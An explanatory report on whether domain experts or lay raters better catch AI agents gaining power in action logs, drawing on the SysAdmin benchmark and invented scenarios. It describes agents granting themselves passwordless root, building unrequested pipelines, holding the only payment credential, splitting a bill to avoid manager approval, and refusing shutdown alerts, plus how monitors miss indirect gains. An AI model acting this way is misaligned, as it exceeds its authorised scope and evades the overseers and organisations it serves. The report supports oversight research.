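# Domain experts and lay raters as judges of AI power acquisition

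## What raters are asked to judge, and how their judgement is scored

In AI safety research, power acquisition means that an AI system gains access, resources, authority or influence beyond what its assigned task requires. The concern applies mostly to AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, send messages and change files over many steps with little supervision. An agent leaves a log of its actions, which a rater reads to decide whether it gained more power than the task required. The rater may be a crowdworker paid by the hour, or a specialist such as a security engineer, a lawyer, an auditor or an expert in how organisations work. Researchers don't yet know whether specialists catch gains that other raters miss, what it costs to use them, or whether they have blind spots of their own. No published trial seems to have asked both groups to judge power acquisition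 in the same agent logs, so most of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields.

Errors in such labels matter beyond the labels themselves because developers may train models on them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes a research area called power aversion, in which models would judge whether other agents were gaining more power than necessary, and developers would use those judgements to penalise power-seeking. Human labels are the obvious source for teaching a model to recognise power. If labellers consistently miss one type of gain, the model learns to treat it as harmless. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum post, quotes a more drastic argument that human raters make predictable errors, that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback also learns those errors, and that a system that perfectly maximised what it learned would kill the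 raters. Only the last step needs further premises about how capable the system is and how hard it optimises. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats it as possible that, in ordinary training, distortions in raters' labels persist through the reward model (the model that turns human preferences into a training score) and into later stages.

### Direct and indirect gains

Tests of agents need a definition that a rater can apply to a log. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of models working as system administrators, defines power-seeking as any behaviour in which the system attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task needs. To apply this definition, a rater must see that the agent gained something and know how much the task needed. A rater unfamiliar with servers may not recognise that one line in a configuration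 file grants lasting access, and one who does recognise it may still wrongly suppose that the job required it.

Theorists define power without reference to any task. For Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, it is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it with the formula

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best total reward that an agent could collect from position s onwards, R(s) is the reward for merely being there, γ is the weight on later rewards, and E is the average over many possible goals. If rewards fall at random between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2, and a position from which the agent can still choose the better of two resting places scores 2/3. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power on similar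 lines: a sure choice among eight goals counts as three bits.

Such measures are exact, but they need a map of every position the agent could reach, which no rater has. They also count power the task required along with power it did not. Thorstad (2024) disputes what the mathematics proves, arguing in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the results of Turner and colleagues most directly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is some way short of pursuing power.

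A direct gain is visible in a single action. In one example from Azarm and colleagues, an administrator asks an agent for a new account that can only read log files. The agent creates the account but also edits the list of privileged users so that the agent itself can act as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, without a password. A rater who knows what that file does can recognize the gain from that one line.

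A reader can spot an indirect gain only by tracing consequences or considering several actions together. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its passwords and keys. The agent replaces an old shared password for the payments database, as good practice recommends, and stores the new one in a vault that it manages. A week later it removes staff accounts unused for ninety days, including the last human account with access to the vault. Every step fits the assignment, but now only the agent holds a credential that the finance department needs, so the department has to go through the agent to reach its own data.

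Gains of this type come from other people's dependence on the agent, which a log of the agent's actions records poorly. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a work of philosophy, treats power as a social relation that varies in degree, scope and concentration, and points out that very little power over each individual can amount to a significant degree of power over the group. A rater who checks one affected person at a time could therefore find nothing wrong. Searching the log for a suspicious motive will not help much either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI system that manages a company's supply chain, where the behaviours that build up the system's power are effective ways of running the supply chain and require no wish for power.

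### Who counts as an expert

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, lists three groups who may label AI logs: the researchers themselves, domain experts, and general annotators, whom researchers can recruit on crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific. A lay rater labels AI behaviour without professional training in the field where the behaviour takes place. A tax lawyer labelling a server log is therefore a lay rater, despite her general education. A domain expert has both professional training and practice in the relevant field.

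Studies require quite different levels of expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) asks for demonstrated expertise and sustained professional experience, giving as examples tenured scholars who study the domain and journalists who have covered one beat for decades. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists with at least one peer-reviewed, first-author publication in the field. A finding about "experts" in one study may not apply to experts as another study defines them.

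Closeness of field matters as well as seniority. A software engineer can read the commands in an agent's log, but a security engineer is used to working out what a set of permissions would allow someone to do next, which is where the indirect gains lie. Huang and colleagues note that even a slight drift from a specialist's own domain can make checking substantially harder. They were writing about scientific claims, and nobody has measured the size of the effect for agent logs, though older work on the professions suggests something similar. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, quote Donald Schön's remark that "the art of one practice tends to be opaque to the practitioners of another". The human annotators in *SysAdmin* were graduate researchers in AI safety with backgrounds in software engineering, so they were expert readers of agent behaviour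 but not security specialists by profession. In the example of the payments password, a security engineer would probably notice that only one party has it, but it might take someone who knows the company to see that the finance department cannot work without it.

### Scoring a single rater

Suppose a rater reads 1,000 logs, and someone already knows which ones contain a real power gain. The counts below are invented.

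| | Real power gain | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags the log | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Rater does not flag it | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of logs containing a real gain that the rater flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless logs that the rater does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all logs that contain a real gain, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

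A low base rate distorts almost every simpler summary of performance. The rater in the table has a high specificity, but four out of five flags are false alarms because a small error rate applies to a large number of harmless logs. The rater flags 6.1% of logs, three times the true share. A rater who never flagged anything would judge 98% of the logs correctly but have a sensitivity of zero.

The eight missed gains are also hard to find because they are among the 939 logs that nobody flagged. A supervisor who rechecks only the flagged logs will never see them. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers who use automated scanners to sample the undetected cases too. The same advice applies to human raters, but the sample has to be large. If the supervisor draws 100 of the unflagged logs at random, the chance of finding none of the eight is about 40%. Specificity takes less work to estimate, which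 is one reason to be wary of studies that report false alarms in detail but barely cover misses.

### Agreement between raters

Often nobody knows the truth about the logs, and researchers then report how far the raters agree with each other. The raw percentage is misleading for rare events. Two raters who each flag a random 2% of logs, without reading them, will agree on about 96%. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, the usual choice for two raters, is

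κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and gives the two random raters a score of zero. Full agreement gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha has the same two anchor points and copes with more raters and more categories; *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* uses it to check its expert labels.

*Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a study in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. Their agreement coefficient was 0.486 at first and 0.851 after they had reconciled their differences. For crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk it was 0.074, which is close to chance. Reconciliation may well have improved the experts' labels, but the higher coefficient doesn't prove that it did, since two people can also talk each other into the same mistake.

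Raters can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. Suppose a second rater with the same training as the first judges the 1,000 logs, and both flag any log in which the agent changes its own permissions. They flag the same 61 logs, so kappa is exactly 1. But both miss the same eight gains, in which the agent's permissions stayed the same and other people's shrank.

The reason is the difference between random and systematic error. Random error comes from tiredness, ambiguous logs and lapses of attention. It pushes labels in no particular direction, so adding a third and fourth rater tends to correct it. Systematic error pushes labels the same way each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias a study's conclusions even when agreement is high. Better statistics help only in part.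 *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes splitting the variation in labels into a part due to the items, a part due to the individual annotators and a remainder, which can expose one annotator with an unusual habit. The method would not detect a habit common to all the annotators, because it produces no difference between them. Huang and colleagues write that agreement between annotators "fails to detect shared blind spots", meaning types of case that a whole group of raters tends to miss. This is a serious problem when comparing experts with lay raters, because common training is what makes people a group of experts.

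### The ground-truth problem

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of correct answers, usually called ground truth, which someone has to supply. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes ground truth as the data that developers treat as correct when they train a system and measure its accuracy. In specialised fields, the answers mostly come from experts. In a typical case, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores language models on whether their labels match those of human specialists.

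Treating expert labels as the truth is reasonable for comparing one model with another, but it cannot show whether experts see more than lay raters. The experts have a sensitivity of 100% by construction, and a lay rater who notices a real gain in power that the experts missed is scored as raising a false alarm.

Expert labels also lose information when they are converted into ground truth. *Position* (2026) describes a well-known mushroom data set whose labels came from an Audubon Society field guide. The data set has only two classes, edible and poisonous, and no longer shows which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. A yes-or-no label for power gains would likewise lose the answer "I could not tell from this log". *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) warns that contested judgements can also disappear when safety classifiers learn from expert labels.

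Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months in a large American hospital observing how 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, assessed five AI tools for reading medical images. All five tools had scored well against expert labels but disappointed the managers who tried them out. The managers eventually traced the problem to the labels, which recorded the experts' conclusions but not the practices experts use to deal with uncertain cases at work. An expert who labels an agent's log from a screen faces much the same limitation, because they can't call the system's owner to ask who else has the password.

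Three other yardsticks can show an expert to be wrong.

**Planted gains.** Researchers can insert cases whose answers they know. Huang and colleagues did this with factual claims in AI-written research reports. A quarter of all the items were hidden test claims, and four in five of those were false because the researchers had altered them. The specialists worked on questions they had proposed themselves, and knew they had to pass hidden tests for full pay. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Given the mix of true and false claims, and if the score counts only whether they told sound claims from unsound ones, they caught between about half and three quarters of the inserted errors. In the same study, experts were far better at ruling on a dispute than at labelling from scratch. After four rounds in which they weighed an AI system's evidence against the existing label, accuracy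 on the test claims reached 90.9%. The method's weakness is that it tests only for gains its designers thought of, so if security engineers design all the planted gains, the test will leave out those that security engineers overlook.

**Later consequences.** In breast imaging, a biopsy or a patient's long-term record can show whether the first reading was right. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that initial mammograms miss up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States. The hospital had no such further test for the outline of a brain tumour or the skeletal age of a child. Similarly, later events can confirm some power gains but not others. If an agent holds the only credential for making payments, this is discovered when someone tries to remove its access and payments stop. Influence over a committee's choices may never produce an event that anyone can date, and a gain that the agent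 never uses has no consequences at all. Later consequences are trustworthy evidence where they exist, but they are slow to appear and more likely to reveal gains that ended in trouble.

The organisation can fix authorisation in advance by listing the permissions and resources the task needs before the agent starts, then comparing the log with the list afterwards. Azarm and colleagues build their test around this kind of "minimum necessary" baseline. The rater no longer has to guess what the task required, which removes one of the two judgements in the definition. This works best for overreach, meaning a single action outside what the user's task authorised, whether or not it adds lasting power. It works less well for the payments password case, where the agent had permission for each step. To catch that case, the list would also have to specify conditions that must hold at the end, such as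 at least two members of staff still being able to open every vault, and whoever writes it would have to foresee the danger.

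## Why expertise should help, and why it might not

Professional training teaches people to foresee dangers of this kind, but each profession teaches its own set. The following example is invented.

A furniture wholesaler gives an AI agent the sole job of keeping purchasing running smoothly through March. On the 3rd, the agent creates a service account (a login for a program rather than a person) with no expiry date, so that the nightly stock report won't fail when a password lapses. On the 11th, while renewing a timber contract, it adds a clause that lets "the purchasing system" renew on the same terms each year without another signature. The next week it splits a £36,000 bill into four payments of £9,000, because a manager must approve any payment of £10,000 or more and the manager is on holiday. Staff in purchasing and finance used to email each other about approvals, but the agent answers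 faster. By the 31st, every approval between the two departments goes through it, and nobody updates the old shared list.

Each step helped keep purchasing running. Together, the steps left the agent with permanent access, authority to extend a contract, a way to spend money without going through a manager, and control over what each department learned about the other's decisions.

No published study seems to have asked different professions to judge such a log, so these are guesses based on the work each profession does. A security engineer would probably notice the service account first, because it will outlast the job and whoever holds its credential could get back in if the company shut the agent out. The four payments would mean little to her, since an authorised account made valid transfers. A lawyer would notice the renewal clause, because the supplier could hold the company to a contract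 that no employee chose to extend, but he would take the service account for routine IT work. An auditor knows to look for sums just below a limit, so she would soon add the four payments together, but she might welcome the new approvals channel because one party now records every decision in one place. Only someone who studies organisations would be likely to see that finance can no longer independently check what purchasing wants, and that person might never open the contract.

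Specialists may also excuse actions in their own field because they see them so often. An engineer who has created dozens of accounts without expiry dates, to stop overnight jobs from failing, may not question one more. A contracts specialist may overlook an automatic renewal clause because such clauses are common in supply contracts. An auditor who has watched managers split bills to get through a holiday week may dismiss split payments as sloppy, and a specialist in organisations may excuse a workaround because staff everywhere find ways around slow procedures. A lay rater has none of these habits, and anyone who has waited for a boss to approve an expense claim might find four payments of £9,000 plainly suspicious.

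### Three steps to a detection

To catch a power gain, a rater has to notice the action, trace its consequence, and judge that nobody authorised the result. Let n be the chance that she notices the action, t the chance that she traces the consequence once she has noticed, and a the chance that she judges it unauthorised once she has traced it. Then

chance of detection = n × t × a

Multiplying the chances is valid even if the steps are related, because each is the chance of success given success at the step before. The product doesn't count cases where a rater flags the right log for the wrong reason.

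*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, with three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Detection corresponds to n, and interpretation covers both t and a. Availability comes before n, t and a. If the wholesaler's log contains only the agent's own commands, the abandoned approvals list isn't in it, and n is zero for every rater, whatever their profession.

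Researchers have studied radiologists' misses in particular detail. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of errors, the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule. In another 25%, it rested on the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked at the nodule for longer but still didn't identify it.

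Those shares don't transfer to other tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of CT lung screening that found relatively few decision errors, and a study of virtual flights through the colon that found almost no search errors. The time limit is also crude, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. But the X-ray study does show that a trained person can look straight at a target and miss it, which is the possibility that matters for agent logs.

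The table below puts invented numbers into the model.

| Rater and case | n | t | a | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Expert, outside own field | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Expert, inside own field | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Expert, inside own field, practice seems normal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Expert, inside own field, action too familiar to register | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14% |

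Expertise triples t here, so the expert does better than the lay rater unless familiarity cuts n × a to less than a third of its former value. In the last two rows, n × a falls to a quarter of that value, and the expert does slightly worse than the lay rater.

The two kinds of rater also fail at different points. Out of 100 gains, the lay rater misses 81, and in 56 of those cases she notices the action but doesn't see where it leads. The expert who finds the practice normal misses 86, and in 58 of those he sees where the action leads but thinks it is acceptable. A note beside the log explaining what a service account can do would help the lay rater a great deal, but it would hardly help this expert, who needs to be told what the task required. A developer who knows only the two detection rates, 19% and 14%, can't tell which remedy to choose.

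Familiarity can lower n because experts read selectively. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* reports an experiment in which experts facing a complex and fairly ill-structured problem chose fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices did. The experts also judged more accurately and were more confident in their judgements. Selective reading is efficient in most cases, but an experienced reader may miss the revealing line in an unusual log because they have learned to skip lines like it.

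Indirect gains lower n for experts and lay raters alike. If a gain shows only when a rater connects four actions, and she has an independent 0.8 chance of noticing each, she will notice all four only 41% of the time. Logs with several gains add a problem that radiologists call the subsequent search miss, in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to overlook the next. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cites a study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, and recognition failures were 20% more common when an image held several targets. By analogy, a security engineer who has just found the service account may feel that she has done her job and read the rest of the month's log less carefully.

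A different kind of training might raise n in every field. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert might well pause over all four of the agent's actions, yet be no better than a lay rater at working out what the renewal clause legally means.

### When expert intuition is reliable

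The values of t and a depend on what members of a profession have had the chance to learn. Psychologists disagreed about this for decades. Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that it offers cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had prolonged practice in it with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

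Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Political experts making long-term forecasts do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein discuss research by Philip Tetlock in which such experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, presumably because large historical developments don't provide cues that anyone could learn.

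People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the patients he had picked out, and his record looked excellent. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like this wicked environments.

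*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that some researchers admired experts and others did not because they had studied different kinds of tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. Shanteau's review found skill among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Later reviewers broadly agree. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

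Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. In their example, which is close to this report's subject, auditors who are expert with hard data, such as unpaid customer bills, may do much less well with soft data, such as indications of fraud. Their only source is a personal communication from Shanteau, so the example is better treated as an informed opinion than as a measured result.

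Experts often don't notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, although engineers, weather forecasters and others who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for error seem to know their limits better. An expert rater's certainty that a log is harmless is therefore weak evidence that it is.

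### Do AI power gains meet the conditions?

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes a general case for using experts to judge AI systems. It claims that fields such as legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably contain important tasks that satisfy both conditions, and that experts see the underlying structure of a problem where novices see its surface. Forum AI, the organisation behind the paper, builds evaluations from expert judgement and has an interest in that conclusion. Even if the paper is right about lawyers practising law, fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt that their skill carries over to a different task, such as deciding whether an AI agent gained more authority than it needed.

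Experts should recognize some cues, such as credentials left active and payments kept just under a limit, because people did these things long before AI agents did. There is no equally clear sign that two departments have become dependent on a go-between. Gaube and colleagues note that signals from AI systems may emerge only in aggregate or be spread over several components, as in the approvals channel. Any single cue is also less useful when real gains in power are rare. Kahneman and Klein class the prediction of loan defaults as a low-validity task because so few loans default, and they recommend leaving it to algorithms. At the 2% base rate used earlier, a rater who reads forty logs a day would see about four real gains in a working week, among nearly two hundred harmless logs, many of which contain the same suspicious-looking lines.

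The case for expertise is weakest on feedback. Most people who label logs never learn whether their answers were right. If a supervisor reviews only the flagged logs, a rater hears about her false alarms but not her misses. She learns to flag fewer logs, and her record appears to improve because nobody checks the logs where she missed an AI gaining power.

Experts get feedback from their ordinary work, but some get more than others. An engineer can check within seconds whether an old credential still opens a database, while a lawyer may wait years for a dispute to test a clause. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that ordinary work on many public accounting tasks is unlikely to provide the experience that expert performance needs. Specialists in organisations get even less feedback, since a reorganisation takes years to play out and nobody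 sees what would have happened without it. It seems reasonable to expect the largest advantage in t from security engineers judging technical access, and the smallest from specialists judging dependence and influence. No profession offers quick feedback on a, because no experiment can settle whether a task needed a permission.

The best argument for using experts here is that they can sense when something is abnormal. Kahneman and Klein say that one mark of authentic expertise is the ability to recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, and someone who has seen a thousand service accounts should notice an odd one sooner than a lay rater would. This argument works well when the agent gains power in ways that look strange, but is much weaker when the agent does what a busy employee would have done, as it did throughout March.

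Researchers could supply some of the missing feedback by planting known gains among the logs and telling raters at once whether they caught them, much as the interviews with neonatal nurses led to a training programme for newcomers. They could also replace some intuition with rules. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules were more accurate than human judges in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Raters of agent logs might use a checklist to check whether any credential still works after the task ends, or whether any two people can now reach each other only through the agent.

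Lay raters could use the same checklist, which might reduce the advantage of hiring experts. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* proposes that experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems, and least on problems with very high or very low structure. If this holds for judging power gains, the result of comparing experts with lay raters will depend heavily on how much guidance the researchers give both groups.

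### Testing whether blind spots close or move

Researchers usually compare two groups by their overall detection rates. These rates can show that experts catch more gains, but not whether they catch the same gains as lay raters plus some extra ones. To find that out, researchers need to cross-tabulate the real gains that each group caught and missed, then look at the discordant cases, where one group caught a real gain and the other missed it. Expertise reduces the number of missed gains if almost all discordant cases favour the experts, but it changes which gains are missed if many cases go each way.

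Here are two invented studies, each with 100 real gains. In the study below, expertise narrows the gap.

| | Lay raters catch | Lay raters miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts catch | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Experts miss | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In this one, it moves the blind spots.

| | Lay raters catch | Lay raters miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts catch | 15 | 45 | 60 |
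| Experts miss | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Experts catch 60% and lay raters 40% in both studies, so the two can't be distinguished by their overall rates. The 20-point difference equals the gains that only experts caught minus the gains that only lay raters caught, which is 22 − 2 in the study where the gap narrows and 45 − 25 in the study where the blind spots move. A company that replaced its lay raters with experts would catch 22 gains it had been missing and miss 2 it had been catching in the first study, but would catch 45 and miss 25 in the second. If it kept both groups and followed up every flag from either, it would catch 62 gains in the first study and 85 in the second, but it would also have to follow up every false alarm. How best to combine raters is a separate problem.

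Some discordant cases arise by chance. If experts miss 40 gains through lapses of attention, lay raters who catch 40% of all gains will catch about 16 of those. The 25 in the second study is well above that figure, and the 2 in the first is well below it. A lay group that flagged 40% of all logs at random would also catch about 16, so researchers need to report false alarms next to the table. Using several raters in each group, and counting a gain as caught when most of them flag it, would average out the lapses. Sorting the discordant cases by type would then show whether experts have a systematic blind spot. If the gains that only lay raters caught were mostly split payments and informal workarounds, that would suggest experts missed them because of professional habit rather than chance.

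A small study can't easily show that expertise narrows the gap without ever widening it. If a study finds twenty discordant cases and all of them favour the experts, the true share favouring lay raters could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The list of real gains must also come from a source other than the experts' labels, because otherwise no gain could count as caught by lay raters alone.

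## Logs of AI agents labelled for power-seeking

Few people have labelled agent logs for power acquisition, and those who did mostly reviewed the verdicts of a model judge, which is a language model prompted to label another system's behaviour. The judge labels every log, and people then check some of its labels. Their contribution depends on which logs they see and what they know about the work recorded in them.

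### System administration logs

The most direct labels come from *SysAdmin*, the test of models as system administrators. Azarm and colleagues gave seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI control of a Linux machine inside an isolated container. Each model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and had to state its reasoning with every command. The researchers repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, which varied whether the model faced termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests and whether it knew that someone would review its work for shortcuts. This produced 2,800 tasks, each counted as one log.

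The labels covered five dimensions: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification (which includes stretching a task to justify more access) and strategic concealment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models under test, was also the judge, and it flagged 51 logs (1.82%). Based on each model's average scores, nearly half of the flagged logs were from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so there is no obvious sign that the judge favoured its own work.

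Two AI safety researchers with software backgrounds then read all 51 flagged logs and a random 51 of the unflagged ones. They confirmed 40 of the flags and rejected 11. They found no gain in those unflagged logs or in some others they read afterwards. Azarm and colleagues then treated all 2,749 unflagged logs as harmless.

Environment modification was the most common dimension. In one log, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its small task, then installed two extra packages and began building a data pipeline that nobody had requested. In a log labelled for self-preservation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed its task and went back to repair an earlier one because its pass rate had fallen below the 70% threshold. This explanation appears openly in its reasoning. Both are overreach, and a reader can see them in a few lines. None of the published examples requires a reader to work out the combined effect of several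 permitted steps.

The researchers also checked that their judge could recognise power-seeking at all. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human evaluators agreed. But this was a very easy test, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge detects gains in power that look like ordinary work.

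It is less clear how the researchers treated gains that an agent made by mistake. Azarm and colleagues write that power-seeking can occur even when the agent believes it is serving its goal, so their definition doesn't require a motive. But they attribute some of Gemini's flagged behaviour to hallucination or lack of skill, and say its score would have been lower if they had separated out those cases. A security engineer might see no reason to separate them, because an agent that opens a server to root logins exposes it even if the agent has misunderstood its job.

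### How many gains could the annotators have missed?

The judge left 98% of the logs unflagged, so the conclusion that power-seeking is rare depends heavily on the sample of those logs. Suppose that a share m of them contained a real gain. The chance of drawing 51 at random and finding no gain is

(1 − m)^51

This falls to 5% when m is about 5.7%, so at 95% confidence the first sample is consistent with any miss rate up to that level, or about 157 of the 2,749 logs. The right-hand column below, which is not in the paper, gives figures recalculated on that basis.

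| | As reported | Worst case allowed by the first 51 unflagged logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gains the judge caught | 40 | 40 |
| Gains the judge missed | 0 | 157 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 100% | 20% |
| Share of all logs with a gain | 1.4% | 7.0% |

The difference carries through to the paper's main results. Azarm and colleagues correct each model's rate for the judge's errors with the formula

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

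The corrected rates for individual models run from zero to 5.56%. They were calculated with the judge's specificity set at 99.6% and its sensitivity at 100%, meaning that it missed nothing. If the sensitivity were really 20%, the same formula would turn the overall flagged rate of 1.82% into about 7%.

The figure of 157 misses is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true limit is lower because the annotators went on to check more unflagged logs, though the paper does not report how many. If they had read 300 in all without finding a gain, the worst case would drop to about 27 misses, and the judge's sensitivity would be at least 60%. To show that it was at least 90%, they would have had to read about 1,240 logs, nearly half of the unflagged total, and find no gains. The paper lists the extension to all 2,749 logs among its limitations and attributes the lack of a fully representative sample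 to limited resources.

The check would also have been more demanding if the annotators had read proportionally more long logs. The judge found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. It probably also missed more cases in long logs, since they contain more actions for a reader to connect.

This arithmetic assumes that the annotators would recognise a gain when they read about one. If they overlooked the same kinds of gain as the judge, they would find none of those misses, however large the sample. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed or whether they could see the judge's verdict. The finding of no misses is good evidence that the unflagged logs contain few gains of the kind a software-trained safety researcher recognises, but much weaker evidence about gains that it would take a network security specialist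 or an auditor to notice.

### When normal practice decides what counts as power

The judge at first flagged many harmless extras, so Azarm and colleagues revised its instructions so that it would not flag unneeded privilege escalation where this was standard practice. Their example is sudo, which runs a command with an administrator's powers and is often typed by administrators out of habit.

There is a good case for this exemption, because trivial flags would swamp the serious ones if every unnecessary sudo counted as a power gain. But the exemption departs from the study's own "minimum necessary" baseline. The models in the test were also supposed to follow the principle of least privilege, a security rule that nobody should hold more access than the job requires. Administrators who use sudo out of habit break that rule for convenience, and the exemption puts this professional norm ahead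 of least privilege.

In the three-step model of detection, this exemption sets a, the chance of judging a traced consequence unauthorised, close to zero for a class of actions before a human reads any log. A lay rater who took the definition literally might flag an unneeded sudo and have it marked as a false alarm, while an engineer who uses the command routinely would pass over it and be marked correct. Azarm and colleagues don't report how many actions the exemption covered, but they suggest that future work could count them to give an upper bound on power-seeking.

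How the researchers categorized refusals to stop a task made a larger difference. Partway through some runs, they sent the model a security alert with an instruction to abandon its task and a code that matched one in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts at manipulation. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for signed credentials. The researchers considered the alerts legitimate but recorded the refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking scores.

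The researchers' definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination, so another team could reasonably have counted the refusals and would then have reported rates many times higher for these models. A security specialist might have excused the refusals, because a code written in plain text in the instructions is weak proof of who sent a message. Claude objected that the alert had arrived as a user message and not a system message, which was true because the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message in the middle of a conversation. Raters with different training have different ideas of what a legitimate order looks like, so expertise could change the result here even if no rater noticed anything in the logs that the others missed.

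### Agent logs labelled for related faults

Other tests use human labels for behaviour close to power acquisition. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) concerns coding agents that do unnecessary defensive work, and its labelling procedure would need little change to suit power gains. Two experts, neither of whom built or validated the tasks, read each log without seeing the other's decisions or the model judge's. They list every action that goes beyond the task's baseline and note where the evidence is in the log. They then discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus. Such a list would make small power gains much easier to add up. However, only the consensus records are used to instruct and test the judge, so a real gain would be lost if one expert talked the other out of it.

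The annotators in *ATBench* (2026) resembled those in *SysAdmin*. Three graduate students in computer science, all with research backgrounds in agent safety, classified 50 logs of unsafe behaviour. They matched the benchmark's final label in 80% to 88% of cases for the resulting harm, but in only 60% to 72% for how the agent had failed. This suggests that people with the same training can agree on the harm and still disagree about what the agent did wrong. Every log in the sample was unsafe, so the exercise did not test whether the students could tell unsafe logs from safe ones.

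In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 logs. They probably agreed so often because they had safety criteria written for each case, so someone else had already worked out what might go wrong. *LPS-Bench* then compared its model judge with the annotators on only the 210 logs where they agreed. That is a sensible way to get a clean reference, but it would exclude any log on which the raters disagreed because only one of them had traced a consequence.

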